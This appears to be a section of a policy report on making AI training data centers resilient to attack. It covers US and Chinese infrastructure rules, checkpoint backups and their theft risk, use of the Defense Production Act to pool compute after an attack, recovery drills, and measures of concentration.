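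China's main rules are its 2021 regulations on critical information infrastructure. Government departments decide which operators in each sector are covered. Those operators must build in security from the start, check the backgrounds of key staff, assess risks every year and prefer trustworthy suppliers. The authorities don't publish a full list, so outsiders can't tell how many AI data centers are on it. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, adds support for AI computing infrastructure and raises the highest fines to 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million. That fine is small for a large technology company, but Chinese officials have many other ways to pressure a firm.

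In the United States, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 is a policy document that doesn't bind companies. The high-security standards it calls for are meant mainly for data centers where the military and intelligence agencies use AI, rather than those where private firms train it. Separate rules for data centers that the federal government uses covered physical damage, power failures and cyberattacks. They were due to expire in September 2026, and Straight Arrow News reported before then that Congress was not working on a replacement.

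Private developers do face some federal requirements. *Data Center Security* (2026), a November guide from the law firm WilmerHale, lists reviews of foreign investment, limits on foreign access to sensitive data, and export controls. These restrict who may own, see or buy something, but none requires a developer to be able to keep working after an attack. A California requirement in force since January 2026 comes a little closer, because it makes large frontier developers publish how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized changes as well as theft.

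The bill closest to the subject is the *Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act*, introduced in the US House of Representatives in May 2026. It would give the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to identify which data centers the government should treat as critical infrastructure and to send Congress a strategy for defending them. The department would have to consider their power and water supplies, especially substations and overhead lines. The bill would impose no duties on firms and provide no money. It also doesn't distinguish data centers that train AI from those that serve customers, so the strategy might protect customer services but neglect AI development.

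The bill's sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, is at least as concerned about people who live near data centers. Some of his constituents live within 100 feet of one, he says in *Rep. Subramanyam Introduces Bill to Protect Homes and Property Near Data Centers* (2026). The bill went to a subcommittee the day after its introduction, and FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act* (2026), showed no further action as of July. In September Subramanyam included it in a package of four bills. Another bill in the package would make national security one of several factors in federal advice on where to build data centers, according to MeriTalk's *Subramanyam Calls for Community-first Approach to Data Centers*.

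Another proposal, Cotton's DATA Act, could make sites easier to disable. It would exempt private power systems from most federal regulation, including reliability standards, if they serve only new customers and have no connection to the grid. Mondaq's *The DATA Act Of 2026 And The Future Of Data Center Development* explains that a system would lose this exemption if it connected to the grid, even for backup power. Developers would get electricity sooner but have a legal reason to rely on a single source. Congress could fix this by letting exempt systems connect to the grid in emergencies.

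Most lawmakers have been more interested in electricity costs. Broadband Breakfast reports that the House voted 417 to 3 in September for a measure on who pays for grid upgrades, but that it then stalled in the Senate. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed expires when the new Congress meets in January 2027, with Democrats in control of the House. Subramanyam, a Democrat, could then reintroduce the security bill with better prospects. Even if Congress passed it that month, the strategy wouldn't be due until July, and Congress would have to pass another law to make firms carry it out.

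## Preparing to recover and testing whether exposure has fallen

A government and its developers can plan for recovery without waiting for Congress. They have to start early, because saved copies, signed contracts and other preparations that speed recovery help only if they exist before the attack.

### The order of recovery

| Step | Who decides | What to agree beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the attack and identify the attacker | The developer confirms it; the government names the attacker | Whom to call and what evidence to share |
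| Protect what survives | The developer, with police or soldiers for physical threats | Who may disconnect systems without asking executives |
| Restore power and networks | The utility and the grid operator | Where AI training ranks among electricity users |
| Restart from a saved checkpoint | The developer | Which site takes over and whose work it displaces |
| Reassign compute | The chips' owners, then the government if they can't agree | Prices, priorities and an end date |
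| Replace equipment | The developer, with government help | Shared spares and places in manufacturers' queues |

The steps overlap. Engineers can restart a training run while investigators are still working out who attacked it. Only retaliation has to wait for that answer. But the developer needs to know within hours whether there was an attack at all, because the attacker may strike again.

Since no US agency has the job of leading the response to an attack on a data center, the plan has to name one. It should also specify what evidence the developer will hand over. Companies that share data about an intrusion may fear lawsuits. The 2015 law that protects them lapsed in September 2025, according to the American Security Project, and its current extension lasts only until December 11, 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035, according to DiMolfetta's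 *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026).

To protect what survives an attack, the developer should first stop automatic updates to its backups, since a corrupted model could overwrite the good copies. Then it can disconnect the affected machines and add guards at its other sites. Investigators will want the damaged machines left alone, but engineers will want them running, so the developer could plan to keep a sample as evidence and release the rest to the engineers.

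Power should return in stages. The American Security Project warns that hackers could make one data center's demand jump or drop by more than 100 megawatts, which might cause failures across the grid. A hasty restart could cause a similar swing by accident, so the grid operator should set the pace. The government should decide in advance where AI training ranks in the order for restoring power, and it would be hard to defend putting it ahead of hospitals and water plants.

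### Restarting from a checkpoint

To continue a run exactly where it stopped, a developer needs more than the weights. It also needs the running averages that the training program keeps for each weight, a record of which data the model has already seen, and the code and settings. In a common setup, the weights and averages take up about 14 bytes per weight, or 14 terabytes for a model with one trillion weights. Over a 10-gigabit business connection, sending them takes

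$$\frac{14 \times 10^{12} \times 8}{10^{10}} = 11{,}200 \text{ seconds}$$

or about three hours. A developer can therefore save a full copy at another site every day, and would lose little more than a day of training if an attack destroyed the main site.

The newest copy isn't always safe to restore, because if a saboteur altered the run three weeks ago, every copy made since then is suspect. For a 90-day run, a developer could keep one copy for each of the last seven days and one for each of the 13 weeks. Those 20 copies would take up 280 terabytes and fit on 14 large hard drives.

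Finding somewhere to restart the run is harder, because only about 1% of data center capacity is available, according to the American Security Project. The run will probably displace other work. The developer should choose that work in advance, starting with its own less useful experiments, and warn any customers who might lose service.

### Keeping copies safe from thieves

Every extra copy lowers the chance that an attack destroys them all, but gives thieves another site to steal from. The table assumes that each storage site has a 10% chance of being destroyed in a war and a 2% chance of a successful theft, independently of the others.

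| Copies | Chance of losing all of them | Chance that thieves get at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 2 | 1% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 10% |

Two or three storage sites are enough on these numbers, because more sites would mainly increase the risk of theft. The sites should be far apart and belong to different companies.

Encryption eases the conflict. A developer can encrypt the stored copies and split the key into five parts, any three of which unlock it, with each part held by a different person in a different place. If each part has a 2% chance of being stolen, the chance that a thief collects three is under 0.01%. But encryption also makes every copy useless if the key is lost. If each part has a 10% chance of being lost in an attack, there is a 0.9% chance that fewer than the required three remain.

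A lab that strictly limits outgoing data would have to send encrypted copies of its weights to the backup site by courier. Encryption protects the weights only in storage, but the backup site has to decrypt them once it starts training. From that day, it needs security as good as the main site's.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that defense and intelligence agencies help write common guidelines for protecting model weights from theft and test them in a government facility. The same facility could store backup copies of the weights. If the key to a backup were split into five parts, a developer that doesn't want the government using its model could give officials no more than two.

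### Directing private compute in an emergency

Pooling surviving compute could cancel much of the delay from an attack, but most of the chips belong to private companies. The main American law for directing those companies is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which presidents have used in wars, disasters and shortages.

| Power | What the government can do | How much it has used the power |
|---|---|---|
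| Priority orders | Put its own orders ahead of everyone else's | About 300,000 times a year by the Defense Department |
| Allocation | Decide who gets scarce materials, services or facilities | Hardly at all since the Korean War |
| Voluntary agreements | Let rival firms cooperate without breaking antitrust law | Rarely; for medical supplies in 2020 and more recently for munitions |

Priority orders have the firmest legal basis. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers it well established that the government can require an AI company to provide its existing services to the government ahead of other customers. But a lab's own training run isn't a government order, so to prioritize it, the government would first have to buy something from the lab, such as use of the finished model, and give that contract a priority rating. The lab might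 then pass the rating on to its cloud suppliers, as defense contractors do with their subcontractors.

A cloud company would find such an order hard to refuse. A firm that uses all its chips itself has a better argument for refusing, because companies may normally reject priority orders for a service they don't perform. But the Commerce Department, which runs the priority system, can require them to accept.

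Allocation would let the government assign the chips directly. In *A DPA for the 21st Century*, Baker (2021) calls the wording of this power broad, "if not breathtaking". To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that defense needs can't otherwise be met. Compute might well qualify after a large attack. But the power has been tested so little that Baker urged officials to clarify how far it extends before a crisis in which they might have to ration electricity and computing.

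A company that objected would probably go to court. Baker expects challenges based on free speech and property rights, among other grounds. Rozenshtein thinks the company would most likely comply under protest, because refusal can be a crime, and ask for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. A two-week recovery plan leaves time for few such disputes.

The government also can't use the act to seize a data center, because Congress let the power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Nor does the act make companies accept less than fair market value. It protects a cloud company that breaks its contracts with displaced customers to obey an order, but Baker doubts that this protection covers injury claims, such as one from a patient harmed when a hospital lost its computing.

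The decision would involve several departments. A 2012 executive order that Baker describes requires written approval from the Defense Secretary for military programs, the Energy Secretary for energy programs, and the Homeland Security Secretary for nearly everything else. A training run with no military customer would presumably need approval from Homeland Security for the run itself and from Energy for its electricity. Officials should draft these approvals in advance.

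A voluntary agreement looks like the best way to pool compute, because the companies would settle the terms themselves, with antitrust officials overseeing them. It has to be drafted before an attack, since the agreements for munitions makers took nine months to prepare, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. Companies may also be wary of the Defense Production Act. In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use it against Anthropic, which had refused to allow unrestricted military use of its AI, as Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) reports. An agreement on compute should therefore set out what the government may and may not demand.

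The powers to give priority orders and allocate resources may not be in force when a government needs them. They lapsed for part of autumn 2025 and are due to expire again on December 11, 2026, under the extension in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), which President Trump signed into law in September. Another reason to prefer a voluntary agreement is that the provisions on such agreements and on liability have no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

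During a lapse, agencies can't issue new priority-rated contracts. But the law firm Haynes Boone argues that they may still be able to place orders under existing rated contracts that leave the quantity open. A government could sign such a contract for emergency computing now and order nothing until it has to.

Congress may also narrow the priority power. A bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April would limit the power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The limit would matter little after a missile strike, but after suspected sabotage the president might have to declare an emergency before anyone was sure there had been an attack.

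The Defense Production Act can also speed up replacement. The government used it to prioritize electrical repairs in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria in 2017, and could do the same for a damaged data center's transformers, though other buyers would wait longer. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) argues that the act already lets the government obtain AI chips for a public cloud, and that reasoning would probably cover replacement chips too. In April 2026, Trump authorized the Energy Department to offer loans and purchase commitments to makers of grid equipment, according to Mondaq's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department Of Energy Action* (2026). That should add factory capacity over several years, which is too slow to supply transformers in the weeks after an attack.

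### Testing the plan

Outside security testers should try to halt a training run and corrupt a backup, as well as steal the weights. Some tests should start with an ordinary employee's access. The lab should fix what the testers find and then have them test the repairs, because repairs can fail.

In the most useful exercise, the developer blocks all access to one data center, on a day that staff don't know in advance, and tries to continue a modest training run elsewhere. The block has to cover everything at the site, including login systems, encryption keys and the people who work there. A separate team can keep the original run going so that engineers can later compare the two models to check that the restart worked. If each run uses 5% of the developer's chips for two weeks, the duplicate takes up about 0.2% of a year's compute.

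Rehearsing the loss of a supplier is cheaper. The developer can tell its purchasing staff that one company has stopped delivering and give them two weeks to get written offers, with delivery dates, from others. Engineers should then test a sample of the substitute, since a part that looks equivalent may not work with the rest of the system.

Joint drills let governments and companies test decisions that neither can make alone. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the American security think tank CNAS, recommends regular tabletop exercises, in which officials and companies talk through an invented AI incident, and a formal review after any real one. Drills for an attack on AI capacity should go beyond discussion and have lawyers write the priority order, the grid operator say when power would return, and a cloud company identify the chips it would release. The American Security Project proposes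 adding joint security tests and a compulsory map of what data centers depend on.

Yandex's experience gives some indication of how fast a lab could resume training. The company needed more than two weeks to set up its supercomputers elsewhere, even though it says they were undamaged. RAND's societal warfare games included a physical attack on AI infrastructure, but they don't show how long it would take a lab to resume training.

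A few successful drills prove little, because a lab with a 45% chance of failing any one drill would still pass five in a row about one time in 20. Inspectors should therefore record how long each step took and what went wrong, even when the lab passes.

### What to measure

Five measures would show a government most of what it needs to know:

| Measure | Where the figure comes from | Sign of progress |
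|---|---|---|
| Share of compute lost with the two largest sites | A confidential register of compute | It falls |
| Effective number of sites | The same register | It rises |
| Time to resume a halted run | Unannounced drills | It falls, and the run regains more of its former speed |
| Replacement time for key parts | Suppliers' written offers and a count of spares | It falls |
| Shared dependencies found | Dependency maps and outside tests | More found at first, then fewer left unfixed |

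A low count of shared dependencies may only mean that nobody has looked hard for them, so the government should report both how many it has found and how many it has fixed.

In the ten-site country described earlier, the largest site had 30% of the compute. If every site instead held 10%, the effective number of sites would rise to 10 from about 6, and the share of compute lost in an attack on the two largest sites would fall to 20% from 50%.

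That is a large improvement, but the country might still be easy to disrupt. If five of the sites drew power from one regional grid and five from another, an attack on either grid would stop half the compute. The largest training run that fits at one site would also shrink by two-thirds, so developers would need software that can train across several sites.

The two figures also leave out recovery time. Suppose the original country could replace its two largest sites in one year, while the evenly divided country, which has no spare transformers, would need three. Ignoring growth, the original country would lose half its compute for 12 months, equal to six months of its total compute. The evenly divided country would lose a fifth for 36 months, equal to 7.2 months of its total. The evenly divided country would therefore be more exposed, despite scoring better on both measures of concentration.
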